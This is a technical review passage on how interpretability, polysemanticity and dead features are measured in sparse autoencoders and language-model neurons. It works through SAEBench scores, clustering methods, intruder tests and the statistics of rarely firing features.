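*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations, defines an automated interpretability score that is commonly used to compare SAEs. The score comes from a detection test in which GPT-4o-mini judges whether a feature activates on each of 14 passages. These are the 2 passages with the strongest activations, 2 sampled with a preference for strong activations, and 10 drawn at random. The test covers 1,000 features that are not dead, and the score is the share of judgments that are correct.

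With only 14 passages, the score changes in steps of about 0.07. A judge that marks every passage as inactive gets 10 right, or 0.71, if the feature is inactive on all the random passages. A useless description can therefore score 0.71 on this test, which would be well above chance on Paulo and colleagues' evenly split test.

SAEBench scores also only weakly predict how useful features are for steering, which means changing a model's output by turning a feature up. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs for *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between the score and usefulness for steering. This means that in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the higher score was also better for steering.

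Some researchers skip the prediction step and have a model grade the examples directly. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, gave GPT-4o a feature's top passages and a rubric. The rubric assigns 5 to a clear pattern with no exceptions, 4 to one with one or two exceptions, 3 to one with "quite a few", 2 to a broad theme without structure, and 1 to no discernible pattern. GPT-4o also classified the feature's trigger as a particular word, a concept expressed in different words, a role in the context, or something like punctuation or noise.

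GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same grade to 91 of 100 features. This agreement is encouraging, but the average grade for the paper's own SAE was 4.44 out of 5, and raters who give mostly 4s and 5s will often agree by chance. The rubric also has the same weaknesses as human rating from top examples, and it is unclear what grade a feature with two equally clear meanings should get.

Zeng and colleagues graded 100 of the 5,319 features that passed a filter for activation strength and number of contexts. They call all 5,319 "interpretable", although the filter does not test meaning. These features make up about a third of the dictionary, so the average grade does not cover the other two thirds.

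Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use a score that requires a description both to cover the feature's firings and to reject other text. The judge sees four activating passages and four silent ones. If r⁺ is the share of activating passages that match the description and r⁻ is the share of silent passages that the judge correctly rejects, then

score = 2 × r⁺ × r⁻ ÷ (r⁺ + r⁻)

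The score is 0 if either share is 0, which happens when the judge gives every passage the same answer. The formula also penalizes partial coverage more than SAEBench does. If a description matches only half of a feature's activating passages and none of the silent ones, its SAEBench score is 12 ÷ 14, or 0.86, while this formula gives 0.67.

### From a score to a label

A researcher turns scores into labels by picking a cutoff and calling every feature at or above it interpretable. Bills and colleagues highlighted neurons that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reported over 1,000 such neurons in its summary of their work, roughly 0.3% of the total.

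The interpretability rate can change greatly with the cutoff. Paulo and colleagues reported quartiles of their detection scores as well as medians, so one can read off the approximate rate at several cutoffs:

| Detection cutoff | Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 75% | more than 75% |
| 0.74 | 50% | between 50% and 75% |
| 0.85 | 25% | 25% |

The same Gemma features can have a rate of 75% or 25%, depending on the cutoff. The cutoff also affects the comparison between SAEs, since Llama's lead disappears at 0.85. No cutoff is standard, so a study should report the distribution of scores, or at least the rate at several cutoffs.

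A feature with a single meaning may still score below the cutoff because its description is bad. Paulo and colleagues report a feature that got a vague grammatical description, with a detection score of 0.54, when the explainer was given examples from the whole activation spectrum. When the explainer was given only the top examples, it described the feature as being about food and leftovers, and the score was 0.89. At any cutoff between those two scores, whether the feature passes depends on which examples the explainer was given.

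Other features are much easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. One feature in Gemma makes the model produce words associated with reputation, yet its detection score is only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues measured such effects by increasing a feature's activation and testing whether the resulting text made the feature's description more likely. On average, features that scored poorly in fuzzing did slightly better on this test.

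A pass rule can also turn judgements into a rate. *Beyond Token Scale* had a judge read ten strong examples of each of 1,000 randomly chosen features per SAE. A feature passed if at least six examples shared a stable concept and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain them. In the paper's SAE, which was trained on averages over stretches of text, 34.8% of features passed, compared with 17.2% in a standard SAE. Neither figure is a monosemanticity rate, because a feature that fires only on semicolons fails the test despite having a single meaning, and a feature with four unrelated examples out of ten can pass.

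### Why a high score can hide two meanings

An explanation score measures how well a description predicts when a feature fires, so a description that lists unrelated things can still get a perfect score. Suppose the musical feature fired on instruments in half of its passages and on days of the week in the other half. The description "musical instruments" would get an accuracy of at most 0.75, since the judge would miss five of the ten activating passages. "Musical instruments or days of the week" could score 1.00. This polysemantic feature would then score higher than the original, which had a single meaning and scored 0.85.

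Paulo and colleagues found a feature that fires on buffers (things that separate or protect) and also on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A description based on the top examples mentioned only buffers and scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. A description that included the other words scored 0.95 and 0.93. These higher scores do not show whether the feature has one meaning, the letters "buff", or several largely unrelated ones.

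The explainer's instructions can make it harder to notice that a feature has more than one meaning. Paulo and colleagues told the explainer to be concise and added, "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." A model that follows this instruction may describe only one of two meanings, or merge them into a phrase vague enough to cover both. Anyone who wants to label a feature monosemantic therefore has to read the description as well as the score.

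Vague descriptions often score well because the passages where the feature doesn't fire are too easy to rule out. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but random passages rarely contain the word, so the judge rarely predicts wrongly that the feature fires. Passages that activate similar features would make a harder test. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which many descriptions failed to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

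Bills and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4's descriptions were often too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested them more strictly, treating each as a claim that the neuron fires on all text about a concept and no other text. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

### Features that miss matching text

Even if a description is accurate and names a single concept, the feature may fire on only some of the text that fits the description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to its activating examples. This resembles the precision of a description, but measuring it doesn't require a description, so low sensitivity can't result from a badly worded one.

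For each feature, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating examples and asked for new text with the same traits. They ran 10 of the new texts through the model and counted how many made the feature fire:

sensitivity = generated texts on which the feature fires ÷ generated texts

The sample was 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. To be kept, a feature needed at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its examples had to still activate it when cut down to a few words on either side of the activation. Only 2,061 features passed both filters.

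Of these, 1,347 had a SAEBench score of at least 0.9, which allows one mistake in 14. Most were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 (about 2%) that fired on a fifth or fewer. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between sensitivity and the SAEBench score was only 0.24.

To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, the researchers had people compare 62 texts that failed to activate a feature with real examples that did activate it. The features all had high SAEBench scores, and the annotators did not know which texts were generated. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. They rated only one failed text unrelated. The imitations were therefore mostly good, but not perfect. Of the eight high-scoring features with zero sensitivity, three may have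 failed because the generated passages began with the words meant to activate them, leaving no earlier context.

One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a more general one. An SAE may learn one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Since training rewards having few active features, the mathematics feature may stay inactive whenever the algebra feature fires. The inputs that activate the mathematics feature still share one property, so it remains monosemantic by the definition used here. But a researcher who takes its inactivity to mean that a passage contains no mathematics will be wrong whenever the passage is about algebra.

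Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. On the same layer, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The trend held after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire. These averages exclude the features that the filters removed, which fire rarely or need longer context. The filters removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest.

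## Automated measures that look for more than one meaning

A description that lists two meanings, such as "musical instruments or days of the week", can get a perfect explanation score. To find second meanings, a researcher has to compare a feature's activating examples with each other. Suppose a feature has 20 activating examples, 14 about law (8 on contracts and 6 on criminal trials) and 6 about cooking. A good measure should separate cooking from law. It is less clear whether it should also separate contracts from trials.

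### Grouping the examples

Clustering starts by turning each example into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar examples get similar lists. A program then groups the examples by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the invented case, suppose the distance (1 minus the similarity) averages 0.2 within each of the three topics, 0.4 between contracts and trials, and 0.9 between law and cooking. If the program keeps merging the closest groups until the closest remaining ones are more than 0.5 apart, it ends with two clusters, one of 14 examples and one of 6.

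*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) applied an early version of this method to the neurons of GPT-2 Small, with the same threshold of 0.5. Foote multiplied each number in a neuron's input by the matching weight, as the neuron does, but kept the list of products instead of adding them up. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and constant −4 has an activation of 1 on both (3, 1) and (0, −5), but the products are (6, −1) and (0, 5), which point in very different directions. These "neuron embeddings" can therefore separate inputs that activate a neuron for different reasons. They also gave tighter clusters, with a typical distance within a cluster of 0.21, compared with 0.31 for the unweighted inputs.

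One neuron's examples formed six clusters. Another neuron had almost 50 examples of its main behaviour for each example of a second one. At that ratio, a person who reads 20 random examples has about a two in three chance of missing the second behaviour. However, Foote collected only examples that reached at least 75% of a neuron's maximum activation. The Korean-and-citations neuron responds to citations at 70% of its maximum, so it would still have looked monosemantic.

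### Several descriptions for one feature

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, added written descriptions to the clusters. For each feature, they took 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, embedded them with a separate language model, and divided them into exactly five clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote a description. The feature's "polysemanticity score" is the average similarity between its five descriptions, so, confusingly, a low score means the feature is polysemantic.

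For the law-and-cooking feature, k-means might produce three legal clusters and two about cooking. If descriptions on the same subject have a similarity of 0.8 and those on different subjects 0.2, four of the ten pairs have a similarity of 0.8 and six have 0.2, so the feature's score is the average, 0.44. A purely legal feature would score 0.8. With four legal clusters and one about cooking, the law-and-cooking feature would score 0.56, so the score depends partly on how the algorithm divides the examples.

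Kopf and colleagues applied PRISM to about 60 features in each of four models. Descriptions of the same feature were most alike for Gemma's SAE features, while for Llama 3.1 8B's neurons they were often hardly more alike than descriptions picked at random. This fits the view that SAE features have fewer meanings than neurons, but similar descriptions can all be wrong. The researchers also tested whether each description predicted activation, measuring how often text written to match it activated the feature more than random text did. The descriptions of Gemma's SAE features averaged 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

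The best of PRISM's five descriptions of each GPT-2 XL neuron averaged 0.85 on this test, against 0.64 for the single descriptions Bills and colleagues published. Some of that lead comes from having five attempts. When Kopf and colleagues gave neurons five descriptions of other neurons, the best of the five still averaged 0.65. PRISM scored 0.75 with only one cluster, so the gain from looking for several meanings is at most 0.10.

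Another weakness is that PRISM embeds whole excerpts of up to 512 tokens, so the clusters may reflect the excerpts' topics more than what activates the feature. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The neuron might have all three meanings, or it might simply fire on "a" and "an", which occur in all kinds of text.

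In a human study, seven people wrote their own descriptions of PRISM's clusters for eight features and rated how similar the descriptions were. Their ratings broadly matched PRISM's scores. For example, the human rating for one GPT-2 XL neuron was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. But the participants worked from PRISM's clusters, so the study didn't test whether the clusters were right.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters descriptions instead of examples. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when a comment starts with #". A clustering program groups similar conditions, and the number of groups counts as the neuron's number of meanings. GPT-4o then revises each group's explanation up to five times, based on how well each version predicts the neuron's activations.

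Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These figures cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well have more meanings than most. The count also depends on how GPT-4o words its explanations. One Llama neuron was counted as having six meanings, though many readers would merge some of them. All six were about programming, and they included "#" at the start of a Python comment, the beginning of a comment line, faulty code and unfinished code.

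None of these three studies reports what share of features is polysemantic. PRISM's score has no cut-off, and the other two don't give the number of neurons with more than one cluster.

### Finding the odd one out

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an intruder test that needs neither embeddings nor descriptions. A person or language model sees five short texts and picks the one that doesn't belong. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Marks highlight the activating tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. A feature's score is the share of questions answered correctly, and guessing gives 20% on average.

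The two authors took the test on 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the activating examples were among the strongest. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the humans' scores, though they were usually lower. On a separate set of 40 features, the two humans' scores had a correlation of 0.87. That is encouraging, but both humans had developed the method, and each feature had only three to five questions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged just 27%, so the test also needs a capable model.

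A high score does not mean that a feature has only one meaning. Suppose the four activating texts come at random from the 20 in the invented case, and the intruder is about football. An ideal rater would do as follows:

| The four activating texts | How often | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All law or all cooking | 21% | 100% |
| Three of one and one of the other | 51% | 50%, since two texts look odd |
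| Two of each | 28% | 100%, since only football has no partner |

The overall accuracy is about 75%, which Paulo and Belrose would class as the second-highest of five degrees of interpretability. A rater who expects a single theme and guesses at random when the texts split two and two would score about 52%. The human average of 65% lies between these figures, so a researcher cannot tell from an average score whether a feature has two clear meanings or a single, rather vague one. A researcher who recorded which text the rater picked would soon notice the second meaning, because about nine in ten of the wrong answers here would be cooking texts.

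The actual test can also miss a second meaning because all four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, ranked by strength. If the six cooking texts are the six weakest, they fill the bottom three tenths, so no question mixes law with cooking, and an ideal rater would score 100% even though the feature has two meanings.

To cover this case, Paulo and Belrose varied the test by using five texts that all activate the feature, four from one tenth of its activation range and one from another. If a feature had one meaning and was either present or absent, nobody could pick out the odd text except by luck. When four texts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time, so weak and strong activations often differ visibly. The difference could be a second meaning, a fainter instance of the same meaning,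 or noise.

Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the rater with a small embedding model, which takes far less compute. Its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. They suspect that the embedding model responds to the text as a whole and largely ignores the marked tokens. If so, PRISM's clusters may have the same problem, although PRISM uses a much larger embedding model.

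### Coherence in the model's own activations

An outside embedding model's own geometry also affects scores. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) compare three image models in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. The average similarity between two images is 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, so a score that averages similarities will be higher with CLIP, whatever the features are like.

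Their alternative compares inputs by which SAE features they activate. A feature counts as active on an input if its activation is above its own average from training. For two inputs with active sets A and B,

overlap = (features in both A and B) ÷ (features in A or B or both)

If two images each activate four features and share two, the overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. A feature's coherence score is the average overlap over up to 1,000 random pairs of inputs that activate it. The reasoning is that a feature for bird wings tends to fire alongside features for beaks and feathers, while a feature with several meanings fires alongside a more varied set of features.

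Filus and Pokuciński trained 54 SAEs on three image models and compared this score with an embedding-based one, feature by feature. The correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.93 across SAEs. With DINOv3, whose embeddings are the least crowded together, it was above 0.75 for 16 of 18 SAEs. With CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The two scores agree best where the embeddings distort similarity least, which supports the new score, but they are not interchangeable.

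The study did not include text, where it seems less safe to assume that a feature with one meaning fires alongside similar sets of other features. A feature that fires on "however" has one meaning, but it would appear in texts on all subjects and get a low score. SAEs with different sparsity are also hard to compare, because the minimum overlap depends on how many features are active. Two inputs that activate the feature being scored always share at least that feature, so if each activates ten features, the overlap can't fall below 1 ÷ 19, or about 0.05. With 64 active features each, the minimum is about 0.008.

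Averaging over pairs can also hide rare meanings. In the invented case, 84 of the 190 possible pairs combine a legal text with a cooking text. If the overlap is 0.5 for two texts on the same subject and 0.1 otherwise, the feature scores 0.32, well below the 0.50 that a purely legal feature would score. With 19 legal texts and one about cooking, it scores 0.46. Clustering with a distance threshold would still put the one cooking text in its own group.

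### Are the most dominant features less monosemantic?

All these methods treat every feature in a dictionary equally, although some account for much more of the activity than others. Zhang and Wang measure this with dominance, a feature's share of the total SAE activation on a token. If three features are active on a token with strengths 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 60%. Their framework, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), ranks features by average dominance, divides them into quarters and samples 20 from each. It tests each feature in three steps:

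1. A language model, Mistral 7B, reads the 20 text sequences that activate the feature most and writes a description, with instructions to use at most 15 words.
2. A program sorts other sequences into a strong, a middle and a weak group. The weak group may include text on which the feature is silent.
3. Mistral sees one sequence from each group and uses the description to rank them by activation. It does this 20 times.

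The score is the share of questions in which the judge puts all three sequences in the right order. Guessing would score 17%. For the law-and-cooking feature, suppose the description is "legal text" and the three sequences are about a contract (strong activation), a recipe (middle) and football (none). The judge can put the contract first but has to guess the order of the other two, so the score falls when the description leaves out a second meaning.

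Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% accuracy on a ranking task, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The dominant features did worse in 65% of the SAEs. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). It ranged from 5.9 points in one SAE design to a slight reversal in two others. These accuracies do not measure the share of features that are monosemantic.

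Zhang and Wang checked several other explanations for the gap:

- **Short descriptions.** Features with more meanings might need more words. On 28 SAEs, limits of 15, 30 and 60 words gave gaps of 4.5, 4.1 and 4.8 points, so longer descriptions didn't help dominant features catch up.
- **Firing rate.** Dominant features also fire more often. When the researchers compared them with less dominant features that fire about equally often, the gap was still about 2 points.
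- **The choice of language model.** They used Mistral and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as writer and judge in all four combinations, on six SAEs. The average gap ranged from 3 to 19 points. These SAEs were not typical, however, since the original set-up already gave a gap of 11 points on them.
- **Known true features.** In 71 of 105 SAEs trained on synthetic data, dominant features were significantly less closely tied to a single true feature.

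The result did not hold for every larger model. Dominant features scored lower in 75% of the SAEs tested on Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those tested on three Qwen3 models, which is no more than expected if dominance made no difference.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to extra meanings. On two SAEs with gaps of 12 and 10 points, Zhang and Wang tested the same features on whether they fire, similar to detection and fuzzing, and the gaps disappeared. They argue that such a test misses information about how strongly a feature fires. But dominant features might have a single meaning and vary in strength for reasons that a short description can't capture. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their score does not determine how many concepts a feature represents. The synthetic results, which don't rely on descriptions, are better evidence that dominant features mix meanings, though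 only for artificial data.

### Where one meaning ends and another begins

Whether a feature counts as polysemantic depends on the grain, meaning how finely the researcher divides meanings. The invented feature has one, two or three clusters, depending on the distance threshold:

| Threshold | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | All 20 examples together |
| 0.5 | Law (14), cooking (6) |
| 0.3 | Contracts (8), trials (6), cooking (6) |

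A feature that fires on both law and cooking has more than one meaning at any sensible level of detail, because the two subjects are unrelated. Contracts and trials are related, so a feature that fired only on those would be monosemantic by the definition used here, but a program that counts clusters at 0.3 would report two meanings. Liu and colleagues' count has this problem with the programming neuron. PRISM handles related meanings better because its score rises when a feature's descriptions are closely related. One Gemma feature received five descriptions that all concerned time in different contexts, and PRISM classified it as monosemantic, as did the human raters.

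Foote's method records the full sequence of merges, so a researcher can see which clusters are closely related. In the neuron with six clusters, two concerned numbers of events and were close together. Foote reports that neurons with several related behaviours are quite common in GPT-2 Small. A count of clusters would group them with neurons whose meanings are unrelated.

SAEs do not settle the question either, because larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones. Zhang and Wang describe an SAE with one feature for "they" and another for "he" and "she". The two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76. Most raters would probably accept a single feature for all three words as monosemantic, with the description "third-person pronouns". The SAE's division would give that feature two meanings, and a finer division would also separate "he" from "she".

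A researcher can decide how finely to separate meanings before labelling. For example, they can choose some pairs of texts that should count as the same meaning, such as a contract and a trial, and some that should not, such as a contract and a recipe, then set the threshold to separate the two groups. The share of polysemantic features would still depend on those choices, but other researchers could reproduce it and compare SAEs or layers at the same level of detail.

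## Dead features: what never fires, and on how much text

Every method described so far starts from text on which a feature fires, so none of them works on a dead feature. A feature is called dead if it never fires on the sample of text used to test it. It might still fire on a larger sample or on a different kind of text.

### What silence on a sample proves

Suppose a feature's firing rate is f, and treat each token as an independent draw. The feature is silent on one token with probability 1 − f, so for N tokens

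P(silent) = (1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

For a feature that fires on one token in a million, this gives:

| Tokens in the sample | fN | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 100 million | 100 | practically zero |

A researcher with 100,000 tokens will probably call this feature dead, while one with 100 million will not.

A feature that was silent on N tokens may still fire occasionally, and the same formula gives an upper limit on its firing rate f. The chance of silence falls to 5% when fN is about 3, so with 95% confidence f is below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a feature that was silent on 10 million tokens probably fires on fewer than 3 tokens in 10 million.

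A sample large enough to show that a feature is alive may still have too few examples to label it. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline needed at least 100 activating passages per feature from 10 million tokens. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would fire only about ten times in that sample, so the pipeline would exclude it even though it isn't dead. A study should state how many features it dropped for this reason.

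Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the absence of firings in a sample is weaker evidence of a low firing rate than the formula implies. A feature for Korean text may fire on nearly every token of a Korean article and nowhere else. If a feature fires in runs of 100 tokens, a rate of one in a million means one run per 100 million tokens. The chance that it never fires on a million tokens is then 99% instead of 37%, and the rule-of-three bound rises from 3/N to 300/N. Short passages from many documents are therefore better than a few long documents with the same number of tokens.

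Whether a neuron counts as dead also depends on the text used to test it. *Neurons in Large Language Models* describes neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text is about. A program that skips those positions would count them as dead. But some neurons are dead on very different kinds of text. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on a training method, examined the open model Rnj-1 on datasets of code, mathematics and ordinary language. Of the neurons it identified as dead, 99.7% were dead on every dataset. It defined "dead" by its own activity thresholds, so these neurons were not necessarily completely silent.

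### Thresholds and counts in published work

Studies of SAEs use very different cut-offs for features that never or rarely fire. Bricken and colleagues recorded activations on 100 million examples and separated features that never fired from "ultralow density" features, which fired on fewer than one in a million. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda used "ultra-low frequency" for anything below one in 10,000. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not fire on 10 million tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted the same definition for SAEs trained on GPT-4.

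| Study | Cut-off | Share of features below it |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Silent on 100 million examples | 168 of 4,096 (4%) |
| Bricken and colleagues | Fires, but on fewer than 1 in a million | 292 of 4,096 (7%) |
| Nanda | Fires on fewer than 1 in 10,000 | About 60% of 16,384 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Silent on 10 million tokens | 2%, 35% and 65% of dictionaries with 1, 4 and 34 million features |
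| Gao and colleagues | Silent on 10 million tokens | 7% of 16 million |

Barez and colleagues say the threshold for calling a feature dead should be adapted to the case, and give as an example a firing rate below 0.01%, which is the same as Nanda's one in 10,000. About 60% of Nanda's features are dead by that standard, although every one fired at least once.

A fixed sample also becomes less adequate as dictionaries grow. In the SAE with 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, so the average feature fired on fewer than 9 tokens in a million, and many may have fired far less often. A feature that fires on an average of one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never firing on the 10 million tokens used to test it, so some of the 65% counted as dead may only be rare.

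But rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the training method makes a large difference. Without any countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in Gao and colleagues' SAEs died. They reduced this by starting each feature's encoder weights parallel to its dictionary direction and by adding a second training objective that uses dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The 7% in the table comes from an SAE with both changes.

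Researchers also count dead features during training, often on much less text. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as dead if its activation stays at or near zero for 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens. It also reports the share of features that are silent within a single batch, but calls this measure noisy because it often marks rare features as dead. A batch has 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the formula gives a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens about a 61% chance of being silent on 5,000 of them.

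### Features that almost never fire

Ultra-rare features are not dead, but there are reasons to treat them separately. In some of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, firing rates formed two clusters, in one case around one in 10 million and one in 100,000. On informal inspection, they found almost all features in the higher cluster interpretable and almost none in the lower. They think the lower cluster is an artefact of SAE training.

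The encoder weights of Nanda's ultra-rare features nearly all pointed in the same direction, so the features tended to fire together, and on one input 95% of them fired. They contributed little, as the SAE recovered 92% of the layer's effect on the model's predictions with them and 91% without them. But a second SAE with a different random start found the same direction, which suggests that it reflects something in the model, though Nanda could not work out what.

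A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these features are still dying. Training changes a feature's encoder weights only when the feature fires, so the last stage of dying could take a very long time. If so, the features should fire less and less often, but Nanda saw their firing rates drift upwards late in training. That counts against the suggestion, although Nanda was also resetting the rarest features every 120 million tokens, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

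A cut-off on firing rate can also exclude features with a clear meaning. One of Bricken and colleagues' features fires mainly on abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations. Its firing rate is 0.02%, only twice the 0.01% threshold, and the researchers attribute even this rate to the large amount of scientific text in their dataset. On a sample with fewer papers, the feature would probably fall below the threshold. In large dictionaries trained with a strong sparsity penalty, the two clusters of features often overlap in firing rate, so no single cut-off separates them. Bricken and colleagues could still tell the clusters apart by also looking at each feature's bias and how well its encoder weights matched its dictionary direction.

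### What exclusion does to the interpretability rate

Bricken and colleagues excluded dead and ultralow-density features from their analysis, leaving 3,636 of 4,096. If raters found 80% of the remaining features interpretable, and none of the excluded ones were, the rate for the whole dictionary would be 0.80 × 3,636 ÷ 4,096, or 71%. In Nanda's SAE, only about 40% of features remain after the ultra-rare ones are removed, so the same assumptions would give 32%.

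The whole-dictionary rate can be misleading too. If 80% of the live features in each of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries were interpretable, the results would look like this:

| Dictionary | Live features | Interpretable features | Share of whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 0.8 million | 78% |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 2.2 million | 52% |
| 34 million | 11.7 million | 9.4 million | 28% |

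The largest dictionary has the lowest rate and by far the most interpretable features. If a study reports its dictionary size, the number of excluded features and the number judged interpretable, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### Dead rates by layer

The best-known layer-by-layer count is of neurons, not features. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis) tested OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The researchers recorded which neurons fired as the models processed more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, code, legal text and medical abstracts.

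The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the live ones also fired most rarely. Larger models had more dead neurons. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mainly represent simple things, such as particular words, which are few enough for many of them to get their own neurons, especially when the model has more neurons than it needs. Later layers represent a much larger range of meanings, which have to share neurons.

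If a neuron never fires on 20 million tokens, the rule of three puts its firing rate below about 1.5 in 10 million tokens, though the bound is looser if firings come in runs. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons could respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data. This is plausible for some of them, because the largest model has 5,351 live neurons that each detect a small group of tokens, usually variants of one word. A detector for a word missing from the sample would look dead. Voita and colleagues point out that this would still fit their explanation, since such neurons would be reserved for very specific patterns.

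*Aurora* found a similar pattern in Rnj-1. Many neurons in the early layers were dead by its criteria, but the share stayed below 0.1% after layer ten. According to the paper, the share probably depends strongly on the size of the model and of its initial weights, so neither result gives a typical dead rate for transformers.

For SAE features, the trend across layers may come from the SAE instead of the model. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained one SAE with about 25,000 features on each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers:

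| Layer | Live features |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 83.4% |
| 2 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 86.3% |
| 4 | 97.7% |
| 5 | 99.7% |
| 6–11 | 100% |

Bloom used the same sparsity coefficient λ for every layer, but activations get larger in later layers. The squared reconstruction error grows with the square of activation size, while the sparsity penalty grows only linearly. The penalty therefore had relatively less influence in later layers, which could explain why fewer features died there. The code also had a bug in ghost gradients, a method for reviving dead features. Bloom later found that a correct version left fewer features dead, so these percentages partly reflect the bug.

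### Why some features are dead from the start

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) identified a cause of dead features that exists before training begins. They wanted to explain why the same SAE design had almost no dead features on GPT-2, while 72% of its features were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

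A feature's pre-activation, zᵢ, is its encoder's total before ReLU. At the start of training the biases are zero, so this total is wᵢ·x, the sum of the activations x multiplied by the feature's encoder weights wᵢ. If μ is the average of x over all tokens, the total has two parts:

zᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

A feature's input before the activation function is the sum of a shift, which is the same for every token, and a signal, which varies by token. Suppose one coordinate of x is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a spread of about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate has a shift of −10. The signal is almost never strong enough to overcome this, so the feature is dead. With a weight of +0.01, the shift is +10 and the feature fires on every token.

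Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by comparing the size of the mean with the spread around it:

γ = ‖μ‖ ÷ ‖σ‖

Here σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. The share of dead features follows in four steps:

1. Encoder weights start as random directions of length 1. Across features, the shifts therefore follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero, with a spread of ‖μ‖/√d, where d is the number of coordinates.
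2. For a typical feature, the signal varies from token to token with a spread of about ‖σ‖/√d.
3. On N independent tokens, the strongest signal is about C times that spread, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26.
4. A feature is dead if its shift is too negative for even the strongest signal to overcome, meaning below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the spread of the shifts cancels √d and gives

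P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

With 100,000 tokens and γ = 2, this is Φ(−2.13), or 1.7%. With γ = 15 it is Φ(−0.28), or 39%. The share cannot exceed 50%, because half of all random directions have a positive shift.

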